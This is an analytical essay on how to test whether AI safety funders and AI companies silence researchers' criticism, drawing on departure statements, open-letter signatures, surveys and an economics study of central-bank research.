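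Hope of future funding is harder to code. A researcher who joins an AI company isn't paid by Coefficient, but may want its funding to start a nonprofit in three years. Few people who plan to stay in AI safety outside the companies can ignore Coefficient's opinion of them. Someone who has gone back to ordinary software work is freer to speak, but may also lose interest and stop writing about the field.

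What researchers learn in a new job can give them a sincerely lower opinion of their old funder. Comparing them with researchers who stayed corrects for news that both groups heard, but not for what the leavers learned from new colleagues. The analyst therefore has to check whether a leaver could have known about the subject of the criticism while still in the funded role.

### Joe Carlsmith

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led the team that examined the beliefs about AI behind its priorities. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that the funder "has many flaws" but is, as an institution, "a truly rare degree of good". He didn't list the flaws. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, and wrote that he spoke only for himself.

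The phrase "many flaws" scores 1 or at most 2 for severity, 1 for specificity because it names no decision, and 3 for venue. With these scores, it does not count as sharp public criticism.

In the same post, Carlsmith criticized Anthropic, the company about to pay him. He wrote that it has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it. He thought that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any company try at present. He didn't know the details of Anthropic's policy work but thought it plausible that he would have pushed harder for regulation. He also commented on several controversies about the company, including changes to its safety policy. This criticism scores 3 for severity, 2 for specificity and 3 for venue.

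Carlsmith is evidently willing to criticise Anthropic while it pays him, and a review by its communications staff did not prevent the criticism, so his praise of Open Philanthropy deserves more weight than the same words from someone who praises everybody. However, Anthropic's own leaders talk about catastrophic risk, so a new employee may risk less by mentioning it than an outsider would guess. Carlsmith also had to explain to sceptical readers why he was joining a company he considers dangerous, which gave him a reason to discuss its faults but not Open Philanthropy's.

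His earlier work at Open Philanthropy offers little to compare the post with. He wrote there about AI systems that seek power or scheme against their makers, and about ways to solve the alignment problem. These subjects are close to the funder's reasons for spending money on AI, but they don't address how it treats grantees or whether Good Ventures was right to withdraw from several areas. He also helped to form the funder's views on AI, so one would expect him to share many of them.

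Carlsmith's new job at Anthropic leaves him fairly free to say more. He needs the company's approval only to write about his work there. He can write about anything else as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for Anthropic, though he informally keeps its communications staff updated on what he plans to publish about AI. He acknowledged that informal and social pressures could still affect what he says, and wrote that being unable to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave.

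Much of the discussion under the post was about Anthropic: his shares in the company, his pay, and why he had not signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Someone could ask him which flaws he had in mind. A detailed answer about events before November 2025 would be more useful for this test than the post.

### Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023. Berger (2024) announced in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, on 29 April 2024, that Karnofsky was going to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, to continue his work on AI risk. Karnofsky explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion about his role was a problem, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that he had joined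 that company, Anthropic, in January 2025.

Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy does the best philanthropy in the world. He would surely have said this whether funders silence researchers or researchers agree with them, since he had built the organisation and was keeping his seat on its board, so his praise is almost no evidence for either explanation. He also said he was leaving partly because philanthropy "comes with particular power dynamics that I’d like to move away from". He was speaking as the one who held the power, and his remark supports the idea that money affects how people deal with a grantmaker, but he didn't say that it stops them from criticising one.

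Cotra's record is more useful, because she discussed the funder in public before and after she left. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in 2025 while she was still on the staff, she said that the "almost comically high level of integrity" she had liked in effective altruism had been eroding for years. As examples, she said Open Philanthropy had dropped its plan to publish the grants it turned down and explain why, and had stopped writing publicly about the strengths and weaknesses of programme officers, as it had done for its first two. Cotra thought some of this was justified, partly because many people were looking for ways to embarrass the funder, but her own instinct was to say more. She also said that the organisation's leaders wanted less deep research after Karnofsky left.

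A fair score is 2 for severity, 3 for specificity and 3 for venue, which makes it mild but detailed criticism.

About six months after leaving, Cotra wrote in *I'm never satisfied* that the funder's best work was extremely impactful and its AI team was "really great". She blamed herself for her unhappiness there. Her words were softer after she left, whereas we would expect harsher ones if the funder had been chilling her speech.

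Cotra's essay also describes a draft she never sent, which outsiders rarely hear about. Her manager thought colleagues would worry about her departure and encouraged her to express confidence in their work in her goodbye message. She spent over an hour at her desk, holding back tears, before she wrote the version she sent. The first draft that occurred to her said she was leaving because she had failed, year after year, to add value. By her account, the request led her to leave out criticism of herself, and she meant the praise she sent. Someone who knew only about the request might assume that she had left out criticism of the funder.

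Cotra was already on a work trial at the evaluator METR when she gave the interview. 80,000 Hours later added a note that she had started there, so many readers may have seen her criticism only after she had left, and she may have expected that. An analyst should record both when an interview took place and when it was released. In her later essay, Cotra writes about her own working life and says she doesn't know what she will do next, so it wasn't an obvious place or a good time to complain about the funder.

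### The former staff nobody has counted

None of these three sharply criticised the funder in their farewell statements or in Cotra's later essay. If critics always speak out once they leave, three quiet departures favour agreement over silencing by (0.95 / 0.75)³, or about 2 to 1. If they publish only 40% of what they think, the ratio falls to (0.98 / 0.90)³, or about 1.3 to 1. It would then take about 27 quiet departures to reach 10 to 1, and Cotra puts the funder's whole AI team at around 45 people.

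Even 1.3 is too high, since Karnofsky should hardly count. The three are also among the best-known former staff, and others drew less attention when they left. Tom Davidson, for example, moved to the research organisation Forethought in early 2025. Forethought then published work on AI-enabled coups that he and others had begun at Open Philanthropy. Nobody appears to have published a list of all former staff and what each said about the funder before and after leaving, and without one we can't tell how many said nothing.

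Some evidence suggests that current staff disagree with their employer more than the public record shows. One of the funder's AI governance grantmakers told possible applicants that anyone with substantive disagreements about its approach would be in good company, because many staff had them too. Like Carlsmith's "many flaws", this acknowledges disagreement without giving specifics. The grantmaker may have been nervous about giving them, since naming a bad decision usually means criticising the colleague who made it, or may have thought a recruitment post was the wrong place for a list.

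The funder's staff also differ from the researchers the question is about, because they chose to work for the funder and some of them made the decisions that a grantee might resent. A better group to study would be researchers who spent years at nonprofits that depend on Coefficient and then left for universities, government or ordinary industry. Nobody seems to have counted them either. Oliver Habryka doesn't fit this group because he still runs the organisation that lost funding, so his case belongs with those where funding changed.

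### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies are a useful comparison with funders because one of them put its pressure on departing staff in writing. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused to sign, although he believed he would lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise and let them keep their equity.

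Before the release, it would have been a serious mistake to take the silence of former OpenAI staff as contentment. Some were no doubt content, but others had signed away the right to criticize the company and couldn't tell anyone that they had. Carlsmith also lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about Anthropic.

OpenAI's decision to lift the terms is in some ways a better test than a resignation, because the former employees had already left and formed their opinions of the company when it suddenly became much safer to express them. An analyst could compare what everyone who left between 2020 and early 2024 published in the year before the decision with what they published in the year after, but nobody appears to have done so. The result would need careful interpretation, because learning about the agreements also gave people a new reason to think badly of OpenAI.

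In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter on the "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against staff who speak up. Of the eleven from OpenAI, all four current employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. If the six anonymous signatories had been picked at random from these eleven, all four current employees would have been among them about 5% of the time. This shows that the same criticism became easier to sign by name after leaving, but it doesn't measure how many OpenAI staff were afraid, because the signatories volunteered.

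### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts that reached over 100 million people overnight. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He made this sharp public criticism as he left, as we would expect if funding had a chilling effect on researchers.

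Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value, but he still held shares in OpenAI and criticised it in the same words. If anything had kept him quiet, it was probably not money. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested. If leavers often wait for their shares to vest and then speak, that would suggest that equity delays criticism. An analyst could check by comparing resignation dates with vesting schedules, although people also wait for vesting dates when they have no criticism to make.

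Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. He was giving a judgement about the future, not revealing something his colleagues were all keeping quiet about. He might have reached that judgement over several years or in his last few weeks.

Coxon's earlier opinions would help to decide between those. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher hostile to the belief in AI catastrophe, argues that Coxon was committed to it before he joined either company. He points to a 2021 fellowship at a London college of political technology and a 2022 scholarship of about $20,000 from Good Ventures. He takes the scholarship from another group's reading of the foundation's filings and concedes that the exact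 sum is "online gossip at this point". Even if every detail is right, a fellowship and a scholarship are not statements of belief, and inferring what someone thinks from who paid them assumes the answer to the question that this kind of test is meant to settle. A dated post or message from Coxon would be evidence of what he believed. If it showed the same fear in 2022, and he had said nothing publicly during his years at the companies, the case for chilling would be stronger, though he might also have stayed silent because he hoped to change the companies from inside.

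*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to Fortune, two current employees responded in agreement. If people who stay say much the same as someone who quit, Coxon did not need to quit to say it. However, these employees spoke after Coxon had already drawn the attention and taken the risk. Kuran's account of preference falsification predicts that one open dissenter makes it safer for the next. To use Hubinger as a control, an analyst would need to know what Hubinger had said about Anthropic's plans before 8 September.

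Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, also resigned in February of the same year. In his resignation letter, quoted by 10News, he wrote "The world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to let values truly govern actions. In the same week, according to Axios (2026), an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns, and Hieu Pham, who still worked at OpenAI, wrote that he finally felt the existential threat from AI. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* describes an earlier resignation from OpenAI, in which the safety researcher Rosie Campbell posted a critical farewell message to colleagues and published it a few days later.

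These cases show that some people criticise AI companies openly after leaving them, and that some current employees do too. We can't tell from them how common this is, because journalists report resignations that come with a warning and ignore those made for ordinary reasons.

### How a funder's hold differs from an employer's

Employers and funders discourage criticism in different ways, and resigning removes much more of the employer's power than the funder's. The contrast between the warnings from former AI company staff and the warm farewells to Open Philanthropy therefore doesn't prove that the funder's people are happier, though some of them may well be.

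An employer's strongest tools for keeping researchers quiet are salary, shares and contracts. The salary stops on the last day. Researchers who leave lose their unvested shares, and once they sell the rest, they no longer profit from the company's success. Only a contract can restrain them for much longer, and contracts leave documents that journalists can publish, as happened to OpenAI. Researchers who offend one company can also still work for a rival that has its own money.

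After people leave a funded role, the funder has less power over what they do now than over what they may want to do next. It doesn't have to threaten anybody or write anything down. The staff at Ana's foundation may never think about her again after she leaves, but if she wants to start a project in two years, they will read her application. Her new manager may also depend on the foundation. As long as she hopes to work in the field, staying silent is an easy way to protect her chances.

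People leaving different roles can even have opposite incentives. Someone who leaves an AI company for safety advocacy may find that criticizing the company helps them get their next job. Goertzel notes that Coxon told Time he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read forecast of AI catastrophe. This doesn't make his fears insincere, but it means his next employer was unlikely to mind them. A former grantee who attacks the field's largest funder has fewer places to work where that would be an advantage.

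Money can also change what people believe without making them afraid. When readers asked about Carlsmith's shares, an Anthropic employee replied that the value of their own shares hardly affected their judgement, and that they had perhaps never thought about it when arguing inside the company for something costly. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. If so, an employee could sincerely come to think better of the company and might still think so years after leaving, and anyone comparing their views from before and after they left would count this as agreement.

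The most informative former grantees would therefore be people who no longer receive or hope for the funder's money but still follow the field closely enough to have opinions. They might include retired researchers, academics with permanent posts, and people who have earned enough at AI companies to fund their own work. An analyst could identify such people now, score what they wrote about Coefficient Giving while they still needed its money, and follow up with them in 2028.

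## Comparing funded and unfunded researchers

Few researchers leave a funded role in any year, so studies of leavers have small samples. An analyst can get a much larger sample by comparing everyone a funder pays with everyone it doesn't, on the same date and the same topics. But these are different people, who may have disagreed long before any of them were funded.

In a hypothetical group of 300 researchers, a foundation funds 100. Of those 100, 10 (10%) have criticised it sharply in public, compared with 60 (30%) of the 200 it doesn't fund. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 29 percentage points). But the gap doesn't show that the money has silenced about twenty people, because the funded researchers may be more likely to agree with the foundation.

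### A gap without fear

Now assume that nobody is afraid and that everyone publishes every criticism they hold. The 300 researchers then consist of 70 critics and 230 others, and the foundation supports 10 of the critics and 90 of the others:

10 / 70 ≈ 14%  and  90 / 230 ≈ 39%

A foundation that backs 14% of critics and 39% of everyone else therefore produces exactly this gap, although no one has held anything back.

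The foundation needn't have favoured its supporters either. Suppose that 20 of the critics and 180 of the others apply for money, and the foundation accepts half of the applicants from each group. It again funds 10 critics and 90 others. Here the sorting happened before any grantmaker read an application, because most critics never applied.

A mix of selection and chilling could also produce this gap. If the foundation funds 25% of critics and 36% of other researchers, and half of the critics it funds keep quiet, the public record still shows 60 unfunded critics and 10 funded ones. The gap limits how much selection and chilling there can be in total, but it doesn't show how much of each there is.

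### Evidence that separates the readings

It would also help to know what the funded researchers thought before their first grant, and what they say now when nobody can identify them. The table shows how many critics each explanation predicts among the 100 funded researchers, if fear is the only thing that stops people publishing. One of the explanations is that working on the foundation's projects sincerely changed people's minds.

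| Critics among the 100 funded researchers | Self-selection | Chilling | Changed minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In public, now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Before their first grant | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| In an anonymous survey, now | 10 | 30 | 10 |

We can distinguish self-selection from the other two explanations by looking at what researchers said before they were funded, and chilling from the other two by letting them answer anonymously. The earlier statements should date from well before the grant, perhaps two years, because researchers who plan to apply soon may already be careful about what they say.

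The survey has to cover unfunded researchers as well, since they also hold opinions they never publish. Suppose 40% of them are critical in private and 30% in public, so three quarters of the critics speak publicly. If 40% of funded researchers are also critical in private but only 10% in public, one quarter of their critics speak publicly, and the difference between the two groups suggests chilling. If only 13% of funded researchers are critical in private and 10% are still critical in public, about three quarters of their critics speak publicly too, and the foundation funds fewer critics.

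Another comparison is between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. A funder that ranks 100 applications and funds the best 40 probably sees little difference between number 39 and number 42, so applicants just below the cutoff resemble those just above it in ambition, subject and willingness to take the money. If the two groups held similar views when they applied and the winners later criticise the funder less, the grant is a likely cause. But rejected applicants may intend to apply again next year, and could be more cautious than a winner with three years of secure funding. The analyst should therefore look separately at those who no longer plan to apply.

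This test needs a list of rejected applications, which funders rarely publish. Manifund's public platform is a partial exception, but its grants are mostly small.

An analyst can also compare grantees who depend on one funder with grantees who have several. If fear of losing money keeps grantees quiet, those with several funders should criticise them more, because they could survive losing one. FAR.AI, with at least three principal supporters, has less to fear from any one of them than a group that gets 80% of its budget from Coefficient Giving. Comparing only two organisations would mostly reflect their different missions, so the analyst needs dozens. The causation can also run the other way, because an organisation that wants to criticise a funder has a reason to find other donors first. Some grantees that appear to have several funders receive Dustin Moskovitz's money through more than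 one of them.

### Central bankers and academics

Economists have made this kind of comparison within their own profession. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds to push down long-term interest rates, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Much of the research on whether it worked came from economists employed by those banks. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková et al., 2021) compared these economists' findings with those of academics.

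They searched two research databases for 40 keywords and followed the citations of the papers they found. This produced 54 studies by 116 authors, 60% of whom worked mainly for a central bank. Two teams of two economists coded every study independently and then resolved their disagreements.

| Result | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak effect of QE on economic output | +1.75% | +1.00% |
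| Average peak effect on prices | +1.79% | +0.54% |
| Studies with a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

The central bankers' abstracts also used more favourable adjectives. After controlling for the country studied, the number of authors and their experience, the gap in output between papers with only central bank authors and papers with none narrows only slightly, to 0.72 percentage points. With so few papers, that estimate is only weakly significant (p = 0.085).

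To see whether careers might explain the gap, Fabo and colleagues collected the employment histories of the central bank authors and ranked their job titles on a six-point scale. They could use 33 author-paper pairs in which the author stayed in central banking and had a career update recorded within five years. The author was promoted in 19 pairs, demoted in four and stayed at the same rank in ten. An estimated effect on output one standard deviation larger was associated with a gain of about half a rank, for example half the step from economist to senior economist.

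This evidence is suggestive but fragile. The relationship is no longer statistically significant when the sample includes authors with no recorded career update, and estimated effects on inflation don't predict careers at all. Someone devoted enough to the bank to slant a result might also work long hours and be promoted for that.

The German Bundesbank's leaders publicly opposed QE, so if economists lean towards their bosses' views, its researchers should find weaker effects. Their papers did report an effect on output 0.88 points smaller than academics' papers did, but only two Bundesbank papers estimated that effect. The result would also fit self-selection, since a bank with sceptical leaders may attract and hire sceptics.

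Fabo and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the gap. Central bank and academic papers were of similar quality, judged by publication record, and the gap remained when they counted only published papers or allowed for the type of economic model. They doubted that academics were chasing sensational failures, because journals prefer positive results. They wrote that they had no evidence for or against self-selection, the explanation closest to the one in the 300-researcher example. They had no record of what the economists believed before choosing an employer. They also pointed out that academics might be the biased group. Unfunded critics in AI safety may be biased too, since they may have lost a grant or may write for an audience that enjoys attacks on rich donors.

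Researchers dispute even the size of the gap. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reran the comparison with methods that give less weight to extreme results. The gaps in output and inflation shrank by more than half and were no longer significant, while the difference in tone remained. Weale and Wieladek have a stake in the question because they wrote one of the 54 studies while at the Bank of England. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied in *Fifty shades of QE* that the extreme results came from respected papers that central bankers cited in speeches, and that discounting them would be like leaving major earthquakes out of a study of earthquakes. Their new estimates all showed a gap in the same direction at every point in the distribution, but most were not significant. The two sides also disagree about whether Weale and Wieladek rechecked the career result.

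With 54 papers, a reasonable change of method can make the main gap appear or disappear. An analyst of AI safety should choose the method before seeing the data and publish the full dataset, as Fabo and colleagues did. The career test is also worth copying. The analyst could check whether grantees who criticise a funder lose renewals more often than equally productive grantees who don't. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out self-censorship, because people can fear a penalty that doesn't exist.

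### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence

Open letters on AI safety present the same statement to many people, though the field has no set of 54 papers that all estimate the same number. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The institute's list of open letters shows 134,015 signatures for the statement.

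The letter doesn't criticise any funder, so it tests for chilling only among people whose employer or funder would dislike its position. Companies trying to build superintelligence plainly would dislike it. It is an assumption that Coefficient Giving would too, and outside raters should check this before anyone counts signatures.

*Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one critic's impression that most of the money and influence in effective altruism is on the side that didn't sign the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The critic asked readers for counterexamples but didn't count anyone. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) recorded fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories, none in company leadership.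 Nobody appears to have published a similar count for nonprofits that depend on grants.

A later letter gives these fifteen some context. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which employees of AI companies ask for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the list of signatories made on 28 July.

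| Company | Staff who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, November 2025 | Staff who signed Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google | 5 (Google DeepMind only) | 191 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |

The zero for Meta is doubtful, because the Future of Life Institute's newsletter mentions Meta researchers among the signatories.

The companies had much the same staff both times, so the kind of people who join them can't explain the jump from 15 signatures to over a thousand. But the second letter makes a much milder request. It asks for ways to slow down that someone might use later, whereas the first would stop the companies from doing what they exist to do. The companies' leaders also approved of the second letter, and employees could sign it anonymously. An employee who signed only in July may have been afraid the first time, or may have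 preferred the milder request.

Nearly a quarter of the people on the July list (267 of 1,134) signed anonymously, even though senior leaders of their industry had publicly endorsed the letter. Some may have feared colleagues or future employers, and others probably dislike publicity. If a quarter of a foundation's grantees asked for anonymity, it would be rash to assume that they were hiding from the foundation.

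### Why a missing signature is weak evidence

Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, supports the right kind of global ban on building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. When a reader asked why he hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence, he said he had got stuck on the clause about public support. He said he wanted to work out what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should need but hadn't found the time, and that he might still sign. In July 2026 he signed Pacing the Frontier under his own name.

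By his own account, Carlsmith was neither an opponent of a ban nor a supporter who was too afraid to sign, and his other public statements make fear an unlikely explanation. An analyst who had only the list of signatories would have put him in one of those two categories.

Other people refused to sign for their own reasons. Several explained them in the comments on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post about the letter by Max Tegmark, the institute's president. One had signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk and liked the new letter's first condition, but didn't think a poll or vote should settle such a question. An OpenAI researcher found the text too vague and expected a ban to drive development into secrecy.

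However, Tegmark reports that someone at a leading AI company told him he would sign the letter if it weren't for the effect on his career. This is a second-hand account of one unnamed person, and it concerns an employer rather than a grantmaker. By contrast, the OpenAI researcher wrote that, as far as he knew, colleagues who had backed a California AI safety bill had suffered no pushback. He encouraged anyone at OpenAI who agreed with the letter to sign it. Another commenter replied that no one could promise protection from every future manager.

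A single missing signature is weak evidence that fear stops people from signing. If half of a group supports a ban and one supporter in ten signs when free to do so, 5% of the group will sign. If fear cuts the rate to one supporter in twenty, 2.5% will. The probability that a given member doesn't sign is 95% without fear and 97.5% with it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.975 / 0.95, or about 1.03.

Frequent signers of open letters are more informative. *Individual Signatories*, the list for a Global Call for AI Red Lines, also gives employers, and several AI company employees appear on both it and Pacing the Frontier, including Fabien Roger of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI. When someone signs most letters on AI risk, shyness or lack of time is unlikely to explain why they didn't sign another. If such people consistently skip the letters their funder would dislike, they either disagree with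 those letters or are being careful not to displease the funder.

Tegmark also invited nervous employees to email him and offer to sign if a certain number of colleagues did too. The number of offers would measure fear fairly directly, since someone who disagrees with a letter has no reason to make such an offer. Tegmark doesn't seem to have said how many he received.

### Surveys that record an employer

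A survey avoids some of these problems because everyone gets the same question and those who answer no are counted. The best-known survey with results by organisation is now years old. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk, at places including OpenAI, several research institutes and Open Philanthropy. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports that 44 replied, 27 of whom gave their affiliation, which was optional.

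In one question, respondents estimated the probability that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. Respondents from MIRI gave an average of 70% and those from other named organisations about 19%, according to *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a companion post where readers guessed the results.

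Only five respondents said they were from MIRI, but a gap of 51 points is hard to dismiss. Fear of publicity probably explains little of it, because Bensinger removed names before releasing the data. MIRI had argued for years that AI was likely to end in disaster, so it attracted people who believed this, and working together may have strengthened the belief. Members of different organisations in this field can evidently hold very different views. A funder that prefers some organisations to others will therefore support an unusual mix of opinions, whether or not it cares about any individual's views.

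Respondents may still have adjusted their answers. Bensinger warned that people knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. At least some had given him their names, so they had much less protection than if they had been anonymous. And 17 people left the affiliation field blank, so the comparison omits anyone who did so because they were nervous about being linked to an employer.

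More recent surveys don't fill the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined why some AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe near 99% and others near zero, but it covered the views of AI experts in general, not the influence of funders. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit polled leaders in work on existential risk, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%, but the published results don't divide the answers by employer or funder. The poll also has a selection problem, because the organisers partly conceded a critic's objection that they had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) named some of its panellists with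 their organisations, but the panel had only 14 alignment researchers. If half were funded and the true rates of criticism were 10% and 30%, one would expect about one critic in one group and two in the other.

### Matching positions to grants

Nobody appears to have matched AI safety researchers' stated positions to the grants that fund them. Someone doing this would first list everyone who worked at each organisation on the day an open letter came out, whether or not they signed it. They would then need a measure of how much each organisation depends on its funders, and a record of each person's earlier positions and the other letters they signed. They would also have to check the matches by hand, because a list of 134,015 names is bound to include different people with the same name.

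The sample must also be large enough. If 30% of one group signs letters and 10% of the other does, an analyst needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 10% and 5%, the analyst needs more than 400 in each group, which together would be most of the field's dedicated workforce. Signatures alone may therefore never be enough to answer the question if few people sign letters. An anonymous survey that includes a question about who pays the respondent would need fewer people, because it would record opinions that people don't express in letters.

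The earlier positions could come from a March 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. An analyst could take the safety researchers who signed it while they had no money from Coefficient Giving, and divide them into those who later received some and those who never did. Suppose that 15 of 20 in the never-funded group also signed the 2025 statement, but 5 of 20 in the funded group did. The opinions they held in 2023 couldn't explain the difference, because all forty had publicly supported a pause. Some of the funded researchers might have changed their minds, perhaps before they applied, and others might be keeping quiet. The analyst would then need to ask all forty, anonymously, whether they still supported a pause.

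## Whether silence follows the funder's interests or the difficulty of the question

Ana posts often about interpretability but never about whether the foundation that funds her nonprofit was right to stop supporting campaigners. Her nonprofit could lose its grant if she wrote about that decision, but the question is also hard, because a good answer takes some knowledge of politics and of the groups that lost funding. To find out whether fear or difficulty keeps researchers quiet, an analyst can compare topics that are equally hard but differ in risk to funding, or equally risky but differ in difficulty. Because the comparison follows the same researchers across topics, differences in their temperament or ambition can't explain the result.

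Suppose the analyst sorts topics into four groups and counts how many of the foundation's researchers have taken a clear public position for or against each.

| | Not sensitive | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 12% |
| Hard | 15% | 6% |

Difficulty halves the rate in both columns (15/30 and 6/12), so its factor is 0.5. Sensitivity has a separate factor of 0.4 in both rows (12/30 and 6/15). Multiplying them gives the last cell:

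30% × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%

Difficulty accounts for a factor of two in the fivefold gap between easy, harmless topics and hard, sensitive ones, so someone who compared only those two groups might wrongly attribute the whole gap to fear.

If researchers agree with the foundation, the sensitivity factor should be near 1, because they can state their view without risk. It might be a little lower, since few people bother to say they don't object to a decision. A factor of 0.4 means that six in ten researchers who would normally take a position do not take one.

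Counting supporters and critics separately helps, because fear of a funder should silence critics but not supporters. If the 12% who speak on easy, sensitive topics are 6% supporters and 6% critics, people are probably avoiding the subject whatever their views. A split of 11% supporters and 1% critics fits fear of the funder better, but it also fits a group that mostly agrees with the foundation, so the analyst would still need evidence of what people think privately.

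The factors may also depend on each other. If only 2% spoke on hard, sensitive topics, the sensitivity factor for hard topics would be 2/15, or 0.13. That could happen because a researcher who is only 60% sure that a funder is wrong has less reason to speak than one who is certain, but risks just as much by speaking.

With 200 researchers, the 95% confidence interval for a factor of 0.4 runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.62. That range accounts only for chance differences between people. If each cell contained a single topic, one unusual topic could produce the whole gap, so the analyst needs perhaps ten topics per cell.

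### Rating difficulty

A nervous researcher can use "I don't know enough about this" as an excuse, and may half believe it. Outside raters with similar expertise can give a more reliable indication of how difficult a question is. An analyst could ask them about each topic anonymously and record how many answer "don't know", how much the others disagree, and how long they took to form a view.

Questions about a funder's decisions are usually hard because outsiders lack the facts, rather than because the questions are technically difficult. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, wrote in late 2024 that most guesses he had seen about why it declined to fund something were wrong. A researcher who took this seriously would avoid speculating about a rejected grant even with nothing to fear. A fair topic for comparison would be an equally opaque decision by an organisation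 with no money to give, such as a university that closes a research centre without explaining why.

### Topics people avoid for other reasons

Party politics is sensitive for reasons that have little to do with grants. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, and a researcher who wants to advise both parties has reason to seem neutral. Social pressure matters too. Three commenters discussed it under another of Muehlhauser's posts, and none of them mentioned funders. One wrote that people in effective altruism who secretly think AI risk is nonsense often give a diplomatic answer instead. Another suggested that sceptics tone down their views inside the movement while believers tone theirs down outside it. The third, who holds several unpopular opinions about AI risk, had not felt much pressure and thought people had mostly ignored the arguments.

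An analyst can allow for ordinary reticence about sensitive topics by running the same comparison on unfunded researchers. If they take positions on 30% of easy, harmless topics and 24% of easy, sensitive ones, their sensitivity factor is 0.8. Dividing the funded group's factor of 0.4 by 0.8 leaves a factor of 0.5 that ordinary reticence doesn't explain. Self-selection could still explain some of that, since the funded group may contain fewer people with a complaint to make.

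### Wikipedia readers after June 2013

Nobody appears to have run this test on AI safety researchers. The closest precedents are studies of surveillance, where the feared authority is a government. Penney studied 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which had about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. On a scale from 1 to 5, 415 people rated how likely they would be to get into trouble with the government for reading about these subjects (1.95 on average) and how likely they would be to avoid the subjects if they knew the government was watching (2.62).

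Penney then fitted one straight line to the months before the surveillance revelations of June 2013 and another to the months after:

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

The variable "after" is 0 before the revelations and 1 from then on, so c measures the sudden change and d the change in the trend. People quote different results from the study because these measures differ from a simple comparison of averages. Average monthly views were about 19% lower after June 2013 than before, but the sudden drop between the two trend lines was over 30%. That drop was 24% without the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers because of two conflicts in Gaza. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

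Readers might have been using Wikipedia less overall, so Penney added comparison groups. He also narrowed the sensitive group to the 30 articles that raters found most worrying, whose views fell 26%. Each sensitivity factor in the table is the share of views that these 30 articles kept, divided by the share that the comparison group kept.

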